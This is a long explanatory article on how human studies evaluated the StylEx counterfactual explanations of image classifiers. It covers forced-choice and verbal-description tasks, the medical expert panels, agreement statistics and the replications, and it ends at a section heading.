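Zimmermann and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that their error bars are 95% confidence intervals for the average score across units. They computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recording how much the average varied. They also warn readers that the bars do not show how much individual units differ.

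### People and pictures are both samples

The binomial test in the invented example was valid because each of the 20 people answered once. If four people had answered five questions each, 15 correct answers out of 20 would be weaker evidence, since one careless person could account for all five mistakes. Researchers generally know to allow for repeated answers from the same person, but they are more likely to forget that the pictures are a sample too.

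Psychologists who study language learned from Clark (1973) that words and sentences have peculiarities, just as people do. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain that the sentences in an experiment have to be treated as a sample, because nobody can test every possible sentence. The same goes for photographs. In an example from Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), people respond to faces from two ethnic groups, and the conclusions should hold for other participants and other faces.

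In the StylEx study, the two example animations might happen to show faces on which the glasses are unusually clear. Asking a thousand more people about the same two faces would not reveal this. In a study where everyone answers every question, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(people)/P + σ²(questions)/Q + σ²(remainder)/PQ,

where P is the number of people, Q is the number of questions, and each σ² measures how much scores vary for that reason. More people shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one unchanged. To take invented figures again, if the true accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, six questions leave a standard error of at least 0.06, even with a million participants. Thirty questions bring the minimum down to 0.03.

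A mixed-effects model accounts for variation among both people and questions. In a simple version for right and wrong answers, the logarithm of the odds that person i answers question j correctly is β + uᵢ + vⱼ. Here β is the value for a typical person on a typical question, uᵢ is how much better or worse person i does, and vⱼ is how much easier or harder question j is. The model estimates how much the u's and v's vary and widens the confidence interval for β accordingly. If a study has very few questions, such as six, the model cannot estimate well how much questions vary.

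AttFind picked the top six attributes by their effect on the classifier, so they aren't a random sample. If the claim concerns only these six, the statistical model can give each its own fixed average and treat only the people and photographs as random. A claim that StylEx works for classifiers in general would need a sample of classifiers, and Lang and colleagues ran the forced-choice task on four.

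Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, show that the usual calculations of how many participants a study needs are inaccurate when the stimuli vary, and they offer replacements. In a later article, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, they argue that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than the original.

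Colin and colleagues faced a similar choice in a pilot study for their clicking experiment, where a limited budget let them either test more units or test each unit more thoroughly. They collected judgements on 80 units of DINOv2 and then simulated smaller studies by drawing some of the units at random. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.029 with ten units, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. The last figure understates the variation to expect from a sample of 60, because the average of 60 of the 80 units is bound to be close to the average of all 80. Still, the researchers had a sound reason for preferring more units. Extra trials make the scores of the chosen units more precise, but the sample becomes more representative only if units are added.

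### Figures worth reporting

The most useful thing to publish from a forced-choice study is a table showing the number of correct answers and attempts for each pair of attribute and distractor. Readers can then find a pair that failed, even if the average accuracy is 0.967. They also need the number of participants, the number of questions each person answered, and the rules for choosing the photographs and distractors. A confidence interval should come with its level and a note on whether it allows for variation between people, between pictures or both.

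Zimmermann and colleagues report much of this for their own task. Thirty people judged each unit. Everyone had to pass practice trials before the 40 real ones, and the researchers mixed in five fairly obvious questions to catch people who weren't paying attention. They released more than 130,000 individual responses, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

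## How does the verbal description task work, and who can do it?

In the second user study in *Explaining in Style*, a new group of participants watched four animations of the same coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words, without a list of answers to choose from. In the forced-choice task, by contrast, a participant can match two animations without having a word for what they share.

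For the glasses coordinate, one participant might write "glasses", another "wearing glasses" and a third "glasses appear". The researchers looked for words that participants' descriptions shared, such as "glasses".

### What each rule does

Participants have no list of answers, so they can't do well by guessing or by ruling out a wrong option. People who see nothing are unlikely to all write "glasses". The result also doesn't depend on which distractor the researchers chose. But there is no correct answer to check against, so the researchers have to judge which descriptions mean the same thing.

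The word limit makes the descriptions easier to compare. If participants could write a paragraph, they might mention the glasses, the darker eyes and the tired skin, and almost any two paragraphs about a face share some words. But short answers can be vague. "Eyebrows" could refer to thickness, colour or height, and a participant who could have written "eyebrows get thicker" may stop after the first word.

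Asking for the most prominent change can hide other changes. Suppose the glasses coordinate also darkened the skin around the eyes. Everyone would still write "glasses", so unanimous answers are no evidence that a coordinate changes only one attribute. This matters for explaining a classifier, because the darker skin might be what shifts its output.

Four animations give an incoherent coordinate a chance to show itself, because participants who notice different changes will probably write different words.

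Using new participants made sense because people who had done the forced-choice task might already have seen the same attributes side by side and learned what set each one apart. Someone seeing a single attribute for the first time would not know this.

### What the participants wrote

For the top coordinate of the age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses". For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, at least one word appeared in every description. Only two coordinates shared the same most common word.

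The baseline, Wu and colleagues' method, did worse than StylEx. Fewer than half of its coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, and two pairs of coordinates shared a most common word. StylEx also did better in the forced-choice results on faces and on cats and dogs.

Requiring every participant to use the same word is a demanding criterion, since one careless participant can make a coordinate fail. The one StylEx coordinate that failed may therefore have been nearly as clear as the others. The paper's main text doesn't state how many people described each coordinate or how many coordinates they described. If the researchers used the top six coordinates for each of the three classifiers, as in the forced-choice task, 17 of 18 StylEx coordinates had a shared word.

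Two coordinates shared the same most common word, which may not be a problem either. The researchers used the label "Eyebrow Thickness" for both the age classifier and the gender classifier, so if they compared words across classifiers, we would expect people to describe two coordinates as "eyebrows." If both coordinates belonged to the same classifier, they might be duplicates, or people might have used one broad word for two different changes.

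The researchers call their reading of the answers "a qualitative assessment". They report no average score, margin of error or statistical test, though they put the full answers in the supplement. Van de Geijn and colleagues, who tried to replicate the work, complained that the paper leaves out information about its experimental setup.

### Naming what a unit responds to

Researchers had used naming tasks on image classifiers before StylEx. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to name what individual units of a network respond to. The researchers compared two networks of the same design, one trained to classify 2.4 million pictures of scenes, such as kitchens and streets, and the other trained to classify 1.3 million pictures of objects.

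For each unit, a worker saw the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, reduced to the regions that mattered. The worker typed in their common theme, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the pictures that did not fit. The worker then assigned the theme to one of six groups, which ranged from simple shapes and colours to whole scenes. The researchers did not provide a list of words because a list might have biased the workers or kept them from noticing something unexpected. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three pictures with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit the task without marking these as not fitting.

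The researchers defined a unit's precision as the share of pictures that fitted the worker's theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, so more than 45 of their 60 pictures fitted. Using only these units, the researchers found that the later layers of the scene network had more units for objects and scenes than the later layers of the object network. This was surprising because the scene network was trained on pictures without object labels.

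Precision shows whether a name fits the pictures, but the same worker chooses the name and judges the fit. A broad name like "texture" will fit more pictures than "square grid", even if it is less informative. Precision also doesn't show whether another person would have chosen the same name.

The StylEx study did not require participants to check their answers against each animation. It could have asked them to mark any animation in which they couldn't see the change they had named, ideally using more than four animations. This would have revealed an attribute that was clear on only half of the faces, even if every participant had used the same word for it.

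A name can also fit every picture a worker sees but predict the unit's responses poorly. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The unit's activations for pictures of monarch butterflies ranged from zero to its maximum, and 72 of the pictures (5.8%) produced exactly zero. A worker who saw only the pictures that activated the unit most might reasonably write "monarch butterfly" and then expect the unit to respond to every picture of one.

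### One word for each concept

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how often people chose the same word for the photo segments that ACE had grouped into concepts. In their two-option test, each participant chose a set of segments and described it with one word. Participants answered four practice questions, then 15 that counted.

On average, about 56% of the participants used the most common word or one of its synonyms, and the two most common words together accounted for 77% of the answers. In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These 27 people probably saw the same thing and described it in different levels of detail, so 56% may underestimate how well participants recognised the concepts.

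The screen also showed the photographs the segments came from. Seeing them helps people identify a small patch of metal, but also lets them name the object in the photograph instead of what the patches have in common. StylEx participants have a similar advantage because they see the whole face, but the flicker draws their attention to the part that changes.

ACE participants could give only one word each, while StylEx participants could give up to four, which gave them more chances to include a word that others used. Ghorbani and colleagues reported the average share of people who agreed, while the StylEx researchers reported how many coordinates had a word that everyone used. Because of these differences, the 56% doesn't show that ACE's concepts were harder to name than the StylEx attributes.

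### Can someone else use the description?

People can agree on a word that is inaccurate. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) argue that naming is subjective even when researchers average several people's answers, so they tested whether a description was useful to someone else.

The study used groups of pictures that two networks, SeLa and MoCo, had learned to form without human labels. A participant saw ten pictures from a group and then had to pick which of two new pictures belonged to it. In another version, a short written description replaced the ten pictures. If people still picked the right picture, the description had conveyed what the group had in common.

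The researchers sorted the groups by purity, which they calculated from the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Purity is 1 − H/log K, where K is the number of categories and H is the entropy of the labels in a group, a measure of how mixed they are. A group whose pictures all share one label has a purity of 1. The table shows the share of correct choices when the wrong picture came from a random group.

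| Groups | With ten pictures | With a written description |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| SeLa, purity above 0.9 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| MoCo, purity above 0.9 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| SeLa, purity 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3 to 0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% |

For most groups, the description worked almost as well as the pictures. The exceptions are the mixed groups in the last two rows. People did better with the description for SeLa but with the pictures for MoCo, which suggests that they could recognise something in the MoCo pictures that the description did not capture. Laina and colleagues explain the SeLa result by noting that some groups consisted of blurry or grainy pictures, and "low quality photo" conveys this better than a few examples, since a viewer may focus on what the photographs show rather than their quality.

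Each self-supervised entry in the table is based on 600 answers (ten groups, 20 questions per group, and three people per question). Across all the experiments, 25,829 people answered about 12,000 different questions. In the description experiments, people could answer only one question about each group per day, because otherwise they might have learned the group from the pictures instead of the text.

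The test is easy when the wrong picture has nothing to do with the group. The description "volleyball" is enough to tell a volleyball match from a teapot, but not to tell indoor from beach volleyball, which one of the networks put in separate groups. When the researchers took the wrong picture from the most similar group, accuracy with ten example pictures fell to between 55% and 75%. They don't report accuracy for descriptions on this harder version. They note that a description such as "organism" can be correct but too broad to be useful.

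The same idea would suit StylEx well. One participant would describe the animations, and another would read the description and choose between two new animations. If the distractor changes the eyebrows, "glasses" should be enough to choose correctly, but "eyes" might not be, even if every participant had written it. Unlike the verbal description task, this test would have a right answer and a chance level, and it would show whether the descriptions were specific enough to tell the attributes apart.

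### Familiar pictures

The StylEx researchers limited the verbal study to familiar subjects so that participants would be more likely to use similar words. They excluded leaves and retinas, which was reasonable for a first test, since a layperson who can't name a change in a retina may only lack the vocabulary. But the good results therefore come from pictures where the researchers expected people to agree.

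In their later blog post, Lang and Mosseri write that the top attributes made sense to people "in all the domains tested", as verified by human evaluation. The post also shows attributes for retinas and birds, which neither user study covered.

How much participants need to know depends on the task. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes another human study that used pictures an average person would understand. Its participants had to know what a bird was, but they didn't need to tell species apart. By this standard, leaves would probably have suited the StylEx study too, since a layperson can write "brown spots" without knowing which disease causes them.

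When describing a change in a retinal image, a layperson might write "yellow dots" where an eye specialist would write "hard exudates", the fatty deposits that are a known sign of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina. A study that mixed both groups and counted matching words would find disagreement, even though both may have seen the change equally well. A study with specialists alone would not show whether patients could follow the explanation. *GANterfactual* presents counterfactual medical images intended for non-experts, on the grounds that patients also need to understand diagnoses and treatment options, and for that purpose "yellow dots" might be the better answer.

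### A panel of experts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers for chest X-rays and photographs of the outer eye and retina, and had experts describe the attributes. Some classifiers detected things that doctors can see, such as cataracts, while others predicted things that doctors are not trained to see in such images, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.

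The panel for chest X-rays had a radiologist with 18 years of experience, two machine learning engineers, two experts on the social side of health, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist who had worked across medical fields. On the panel for eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The organisers prepared the panel by showing animations of cats and dogs, some of them hard to interpret. They then showed five animations of each medical attribute, along with the changes in the classifier's prediction.

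The clinicians described each attribute first, and the social scientists then added comments while referring to the clinicians' notes. Everyone reviewed all the notes before a joint discussion. The results list separately where the change is, what it is, and why it might be related to the prediction. For a classifier that detects smokers from retinas, for example, the panel located the change in the retinal vessels and described it as widening of the veins. As a possible reason, the panel suggested that smoking is linked to cardiovascular disease, which affects the width of the veins.

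This procedure is good for producing a careful description, but it can't measure agreement as the StylEx study did, because people who have read a colleague's notes are likely to use the same words. If the two ophthalmologists had written their descriptions separately before seeing anyone else's, the researchers could have reported how often the descriptions matched.

Descriptions sometimes improved for reasons other than medical training. For a classifier that detected low haemoglobin, the protein in blood that carries oxygen, the machine learning researchers described one attribute as "eye makeup". The medical expert pointed out that women wear makeup more often and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the classifier was probably using makeup as a clue to sex. The wider panel then noticed that the thickness and density of black eyeliner were changing. This led to a question that "eye makeup"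 would not have raised, which was whether the effect would be the same on darker skin or with eyeliner of another colour.

Expert vocabulary can also cause confusion. One of the X-ray attributes darkens the whole image, which raises the classifier's probability of "abnormal". Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues call this overexposure in their results but underexposure in their abstract, where a layperson's "darker" would have been clearer.

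The experts could describe an attribute correctly without understanding the classifier. One attribute changed the thickness of the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the coloured part of the eye that becomes more common with age. The medical experts recognised it before knowing whether it raised or lowered the prediction of high blood sugar. They expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction, reasoning that older patients would tend to have poorer control of their diabetes, but it lowered the prediction. The panel eventually attributed this to the screening programme that supplied the photographs having referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving older patients who were relatively healthy.

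### Changes that experts could not describe

An automatic filter had kept 42 attributes across the eight classifiers, and the panel examined 15 of them in detail. Because time was short, one expert in each field chose which ones to examine. The criteria included whether the change was clearly visible, whether it looked physiologically plausible, and whether it repeated another attribute.

The selected attributes were therefore probably easier to describe than the rest. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the experts could see the change in the animation but could not clearly describe or explain it. They do not say how many.

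These cases show that an attribute can be visually coherent even when people have no shared word for it. If an attribute looks the same in every retina, an ophthalmologist might match the animations correctly in a forced-choice task and still have no name for the change. This could happen because the change is vague, or because medicine has never needed a word for it. The second possibility is especially interesting for a method meant to reveal unknown signs of disease, since such a discovery would fail a verbal task.

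### Radiologists and altered X-rays

Other studies have asked clinicians about counterfactual images in ways that require less verbal description. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applied a method based on StylEx to chest X-ray classifiers and had radiologists at the researchers' university hospital assess whether the altered images were clinically relevant. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) describes what appears to be the same assessment. The radiologists first listed the main features they use to diagnose each of three diseases, along with possible secondary findings. They then marked each feature as present or absent in the altered images.

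Such a checklist solves the problem of synonyms, and because the radiologists wrote it, it uses terms they understand. It also shows whether the classifier relies on the same signs as a doctor. But it helps little with changes nobody expected, such as eyeliner, which a list of the signs of low haemoglobin would be unlikely to include.

Free comments can bring out these surprises. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) presents animated counterfactuals for chest X-rays and includes feedback from one of the readers in its study. For most diseases, the animations made this reader more confident that the classifier was looking at the same feature as a radiologist would. In many cases, though, the classifier seemed to look at the edge of an abnormality, or at everything except the abnormality, such as the opposite lung. These are one person's general impressions, not descriptions of separate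 attributes, but a list of known signs probably wouldn't have produced them.

In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists saw animations made with the same method for 240 predictions, half of which were false positives. They rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale, so the main result is about how much they trusted the predictions, not what they saw change.

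More recent work has also asked clinicians to judge image quality. The method in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) produces healthy versions of mammograms (breast X-rays). A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience judged 70 of these and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. In a separate assessment, six radiologists evaluated 100 generated images. The aim was to find out whether the images were realistic and clinically plausible. A radiologist could rate an image as fully realistic without being able to say how it differed from the original.

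*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method that changes the original image much less than current image generators do. Smaller changes may be harder to see and describe. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful for checking a classifier.

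## What does it show when people use the same word?

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the verbal description task with 30 people. For each of ten attributes, they published the three most common words and the share of participants who used each one. Some attributes came from the original StylEx model and others from the version the team rebuilt.

| Classifier | Most common word | Second | Third |
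|---|---|---|---|
| Cats / dogs | eye 0.73 | pupil 0.16 | shape 0.10 |
| Cats / dogs | mouth 0.73 | open 0.30 | tongue 0.16 |
| Cats / dogs | ear 0.90 | right 0.06 | become 0.06 |
| Faces | eyebrow 0.90 | thick 0.17 | brow 0.07 |
| Faces | tooth 0.30 | lip 0.10 | disappear 0.07 |
| Faces | glass 0.90 | size 0.13 | bigger 0.10 |
| Faces | mouth 0.70 | open 0.40 | lip 0.10 |
| Faces | bright 0.37 | skin 0.30 | light 0.27 |
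| Faces | mustache 0.93 | facial 0.07 | hair 0.07 |
| Faces | eye 0.77 | color 0.47 | eyelash 0.13 |

The modal word for an attribute is the one people used most often. A share of 0.90 means that 27 of the 30 people used it. Shares of 0.06 and 0.07 both mean two people, because the researchers seem to have rounded down for cats and dogs but to the nearest hundredth for faces.

These shares measure agreement, not accuracy, and their size depends partly on how the researchers turned people's answers into a list of words.

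### From answers to shares

The supplement to *Explaining in Style* prints some of the original participants' answers, which for one attribute include "bigger glasses", "glasses become smaller" and "Glasses size". To compare such answers, researchers usually reduce each word to its base form, merge synonyms, and count how many participants used each word. They can then check whether the most common word differs from one attribute to another.

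Van de Geijn and colleagues do not describe their scoring, but their table lists "glass" and "tooth", which few people would write about these animations. A program probably reduced "glasses" and "teeth" to the singular. It did not reduce "bigger" to "big". If it also left "brighter" unchanged, it counted "bright" and "brighter" as different words, and the share of 0.37 for "bright" is too low.

Merging synonyms can make a bigger difference. In the moustache row, 28 people wrote "mustache", two wrote "facial" and two wrote "hair". If the last two words came from two people who wrote "facial hair" instead of "mustache", all 30 participants probably saw the same thing, and merging the terms would raise the share from 0.93 to 1. The replicators also kept "eyebrow" and "brow" apart.

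The StylEx researchers merged different words more freely. When five people described a change in cats' eyes, three mentioned the pupils and two mentioned only the eyes. The supplement lists "Eye/Pupil" as the most common word, with a count of five out of five. A pupil is part of an eye, so the two words are not really synonyms. If the researchers had counted them separately, no word would have appeared in all five answers.

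The replication table has separate entries for "eye" (0.73) and "pupil" (0.16). Participants in this task can write up to four words, so adding the two shares would double-count anyone who wrote "eye pupil". In the last row, 23 of the 30 people used "eye" and 14 used "color", so at least seven used both.

If two words have shares a and b, the share of people who used at least one of them is at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b (or 1, if the sum is more than 1). For "eye" and "pupil", the range is 0.73 to 0.90. For "bright" and "light", it is 0.37 to 0.63, so a majority may or may not have described the skin attribute as getting lighter. Checking the 30 original answers would quickly settle this.

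### Naming the place or the change

For one cats-and-dogs attribute, 27 of 30 people wrote "ear". The next most common words were "right" and "become", with two people each, so no more than two people used the same word for what the ear does. The participants agreed on where the change was, but the table does not show that they agreed on what it was.

The answers in the supplement to *Explaining in Style* show that people can use the same word and describe different changes. One person said the ears got longer, another that they got bigger, and a third that the ear "puffed up". The other two wrote "Ear movement" and "Ears pricking". The researchers counted this as five out of five for "Ears". They list only one ear attribute, labelled "Ear is Dropped/Pointed", and only "pricking" clearly matches it.

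People who learn only that the ear is important could have learned that from a heatmap.

The glasses attribute has a similar problem. The researchers labelled it "Add/Remove Glasses", but five of the six people quoted in the supplement described a change in size, and the sixth wrote only "glasses". In the replication, the second and third most common words were "size" and "bigger". Perhaps the animations showed people who already wore glasses, so shifting the coordinate made the frames larger or smaller. The word "glasses" fits both "glasses make a face look older to the classifier" and "bigger glasses make a face look older to the classifier", which are different explanations.

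Researchers can score the place and the change separately. The supplement has six examples, and the last column of this table sorts the same answers by the kind of change they mention.

| Word the researchers counted | Answers with that word | Most common kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 6 of 6 | size, 5 of 6 |
| Teeth | 6 of 6 | appearing or disappearing, 5 of 6 |
| Eyebrows | 6 of 6 | thickness, 4 of 6 |
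| Ears | 5 of 5 | size, 3 of 5 (counting "puffed up") |
| Mouth | 4 of 5 | opening, 4 of 5 |
| Eye/Pupil | 5 of 5 | widening, 2 of 5 |

People agreed quite well about what happened to the glasses, teeth and mouth, but less well about the ears and pupils. Yet the ears and pupils got a perfect score in the researchers' count, and the mouth got a lower one.

Sorting the answers this way takes some judgement. The animation flickers back and forth, so "Thinner eyebrows" and "Thicker eyebrows" are both correct, and the table counts both as thickness. Some participants may also have noticed how a part changed but named only the part. A better form would have two boxes, one for the part that changes and one for how it changes.

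### Majorities and different words

In Van de Geijn and colleagues' table, a majority of participants used the same word for eight of the ten attributes. Their first conclusion is that skin colour was the only exception, but only nine of the 30 participants used "tooth", the most common word in its row. The 95% Wilson interval for that proportion is 0.17 to 0.48, which is entirely below a majority.

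The tooth row is also odd because its three listed words account for at most 14 people. Unless some people left the question blank, the other 16 or more must have used at least eight other words, each shared by no more than two people. In the original study, all six people in the supplement's example wrote "teeth". If the true share were 0.30, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The two studies may have shown different attributes that both involved teeth, or the count may be wrong.

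The second conclusion is that the most common word differs for each attribute, "proving that each attribute is unique". In the full table, however, "eye" and "mouth" are each the most common word for two attributes, one for animals and one for faces. The claim is true within each half of the table, and it is reasonable to read it that way because no one needs to distinguish a cat's mouth from a person's.

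Different words do not prove that two attributes are different. One face attribute has "tooth" as its most common word and another has "mouth", and "lip" appears in both rows. Teeth usually become visible when a mouth opens, so both attributes might open the mouth, with one showing more of the teeth. A shared most common word does not prove that two attributes are duplicates either, since people could easily write "eyebrows" for both eyebrow attributes of the gender classifier. The forced-choice task tests distinctness better because participants compare the two attributes directly.

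A high share for "eye" is also weaker evidence than a high share for "mustache". Someone who noticed only a faint shimmer in a face might write "eyes" because they were looking there, but they probably wouldn't write "mustache". Researchers could measure this tendency by including a few animations where almost nothing changes. If 40% of people wrote "eye" for those, a share of 0.77 would be weaker evidence.

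### When everyone has to agree

*Explaining in Style* requires a word to appear in every description, a standard that is harder to meet with more participants. If each person independently uses a word with probability p, all n people use it with probability pⁿ. The next table shows pⁿ for p = 0.9.

| Number of people | Chance that all of them use the word |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 10 | 35% |
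| 30 | 4% |

The examples in the supplement have five or six answers each. In the replication, with 30 people, no attribute reached 1.0. By this calculation, we should expect this even for attributes that are easy to name.

A unanimous result from a few people is also fairly weak evidence. If all five people use a word, the true share of people who would use it could still be as low as 0.55 (one-sided 95% limit). If all 30 people used it, the limit would be 0.90.

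The number of participants probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. If the replication had included only five people, and the true shares were the ones in its table, about three of the ten attributes would have had a word that everyone used. In the original study, all but one of the coordinates had such a word. Looser merging of words, a different mix of attributes and different participants could each explain part of the gap.

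In the supplement's mouth example, four people mentioned the mouth and the fifth wrote "Meow sound". That person had probably seen the mouth open too. This is presumably the one StylEx coordinate that failed the standard, since it is the only one of the six without a word that everyone used.

The standard can also make a small difference between methods look large. Suppose six people describe each coordinate. If 99% of people would use the same word for each of one method's coordinates, about 94% of those coordinates will pass. If the share is 89% for another method, just under half will pass. In the original study, fewer than half of the baseline's coordinates passed. Its typical shares might have been only ten percentage points below those of StylEx, or much further below, and we can't tell which without the shares themselves.

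### Name agreement

Psychologists have long studied how people name pictures. In 1980, Snodgrass and Vanderwart published 260 line drawings of animals, tools and other familiar things, along with data on how people responded to them. One measure was name agreement, the extent to which people give a picture the same name.

UCSD's *Variables used in Timed PN Study*, a glossary for a picture-naming study at the University of California, San Diego, gives two ways to measure it. The simpler one is the number of different names that people produce. The other is the H statistic, which follows Snodgrass and Vanderwart and also takes into account how many people use each name:

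H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the proportion of people who give the i-th name. H is 0 if everyone gives the same name and rises as the answers spread out. If people split evenly between two names, H is 1. In information theory, the same quantity is called entropy.

Suppose ten people each name the glasses attribute. Seven write "glasses", two write "eyes" and one writes "frames". The three terms are 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) = 0.36, 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.46 and 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.33, so H is about 1.16. If the three people who did not write "glasses" had all written "eyes", H would be 0.88. If they had written three different words, it would be 1.36. The most common word's share is 0.7 in all three cases, but H is lower when the other people agree on a second name than when their answers vary.

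If many participants use the same second word, the coordinate might change two things, such as the glasses and the eyes behind them. Scattered answers are more likely to come from careless participants or from a change that is hard to see.

Nobody can calculate H from the replication table, because H requires each answer to belong to exactly one category, and the table's categories overlap. In the row for the human mouth, the shares add up to 1.20. A researcher would have to go back to the answers and put each one in a single category, such as "mouth opens".

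H also depends on the number of participants. Five people can give at most five different names, so H cannot exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32. For ten people the maximum is 3.32. Small samples also tend to miss rare names, which makes H too low, so comparisons are safest between studies of the same size. Like the modal share, H changes when researchers merge names. If they counted "frames" as "glasses" in the example above, H would fall from 1.16 to 0.72.

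### How often do people choose the same word?

A modal share of 0.7 or 0.9 is high by the standards of free naming. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas where they might use a computer (*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, 1987). Users then often had to type the right word for a command or an object, so designers needed to know which words people would try. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

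An earlier paper by the same four researchers, from 1983, had a similar result. Durusau, who blogs about how people use different words for the same subject, quotes its finding that random pairs of people used the same word for an object only 10 to 20 percent of the time. One set of objects was main-course recipes.

To compare these figures with the replication table, we have to convert one measure into the other. If a share m of people use the most common word, two random people both use it with probability m². When the probability that they match on any word is below 0.20, m² must also be below 0.20, so m is below 0.45. In the table, the share was above 0.45 for eight of the ten attributes, all except "tooth" and "bright".

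The comparison makes the StylEx attributes look somewhat better than they should. Participants could write up to four words, and most of the attributes involve a part of the face with one ordinary name. A recipe has no such obvious name, since one person might look for it under "chicken" and another under "stew".

Two people can call the same dish "chicken" and "stew" and both know what it is. Furnas and colleagues, whom Durusau quotes, addressed such differences by giving each object many alternative names, weighted by how likely people were to use them. In their simulations and experiments, this raised the success rate by a factor of three to five. A list of synonyms serves a similar purpose when scoring descriptions.

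High agreement is better evidence of what people saw than low agreement. If 28 of 30 people write "mustache", they almost certainly saw a mustache change. If only nine write "tooth", the others may have missed the change or described it in different words, and the count doesn't show which.

### Who sorts the answers

Researchers who score their own study know which coordinate each answer belongs to and usually hope for agreement. Counting "pupil" as "eye" may be sensible, but the decision is more convincing if the researchers made it before seeing that it would produce five out of five. The usual safeguard is to write the rules in advance and give the answers to at least two independent coders, in shuffled order and without the names of the attributes. Neither StylEx paper mentions independent coders for these word counts.

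Coders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same category totals but assigned answers at random. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 30 descriptions states what happens to the ear or only mentions the ear. Each coder puts 18 descriptions in the first category, and they agree on 26 of the 30. Then pₒ is 0.867, pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

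A high kappa shows that other people can apply the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be poor. Two coders could agree perfectly that every answer with the word "ear" belongs together and still overlook that one person saw the ear grow and another saw it move.

Researchers with thousands of answers may prefer to let a program group them. A language model can convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The program puts two answers in the same group if their embeddings are close enough. This should group "brow" with "eyebrow", and perhaps "facial hair" with "mustache", without a handmade list of synonyms.

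The researcher still has to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same. A loose threshold might merge "ears get bigger" with "ear movement" because both are about ears, and a strict one might separate "glasses" from "eyeglasses become narrow". Embeddings also often place opposites near each other, since words like "thicker" and "thinner" occur in similar sentences. Merging opposites is convenient for a flickering animation, but would be a serious mistake in a study where people have to say which way the change goes. A sensible check is to have people sort a sample of the answers by hand, use that sample to choose the threshold, and apply it unchanged to the rest.

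### The skin attribute

"Bright" was the most common word in participants' descriptions of the attribute that van de Geijn and colleagues call skin colour. This attribute probably corresponds to the age classifier's top attribute, which the StylEx researchers labelled "Skin Pigmentation". Only nine of the 30 participants used the word "skin".

Part of the reason may be the scoring, since "bright" and "light" can mean the same thing but the replicators counted them separately. When a whole face becomes paler, the change may also look more like brighter lighting, in which case "bright" accurately describes what viewers saw.

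Some participants who saw a face become darker or lighter may also have chosen the word "brightness" because they worried that mentioning skin colour would sound like a comment on race. Neither study tested this possibility. If so, the verbal task would work worst for one of the attributes that matter most when checking a face classifier for bias.

Researchers could test this by showing the same people an equally large change in the colour of a leaf or a wall. If most people wrote "colour" for the leaf but "brightness" for the face, reluctance would become a more plausible explanation, though faces and leaves differ in other ways too. After participants wrote their descriptions, researchers could also ask them to choose between "the skin changes" and "the lighting changes". Someone who wrote "bright" but then chose "skin" would have seen the change in the skin and used another word for it.

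## Do the results hold when the studies are repeated?

Two teams, both largely at the University of Amsterdam, repeated the StylEx user studies in 2022 and published their results in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications. Van de Geijn and colleagues got forced-choice scores within two percentage points of the originals. Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues, who retrained StylEx from scratch, concluded more cautiously that people could identify the attributes "to a certain degree".

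These results don't contradict each other, because the teams repeated different things. Showing the original animations to new people tests whether the original participants were unusually attentive or lucky. A replicator with access to the trained model can also make new animations from other photographs, which tests whether the original photographs were unusually clear. With enough computing power, a replicator can train a new model and repeat the whole study. Only this tests whether StylEx reliably finds recognisable attributes, which anyone who wants to use it on their own classifier needs to know.

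Google had put animations online, so showing them to new people was easy. Training a new model was much harder because Google had released a notebook with the AttFind code and one trained model, for the age classifier, but no training code. Oran Lang, one of the developers, answered some of the questions from van de Geijn's team but could not share the training code because of internal dependencies. The original training had also taken about a week on eight graphics processors.

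### Thirty new people

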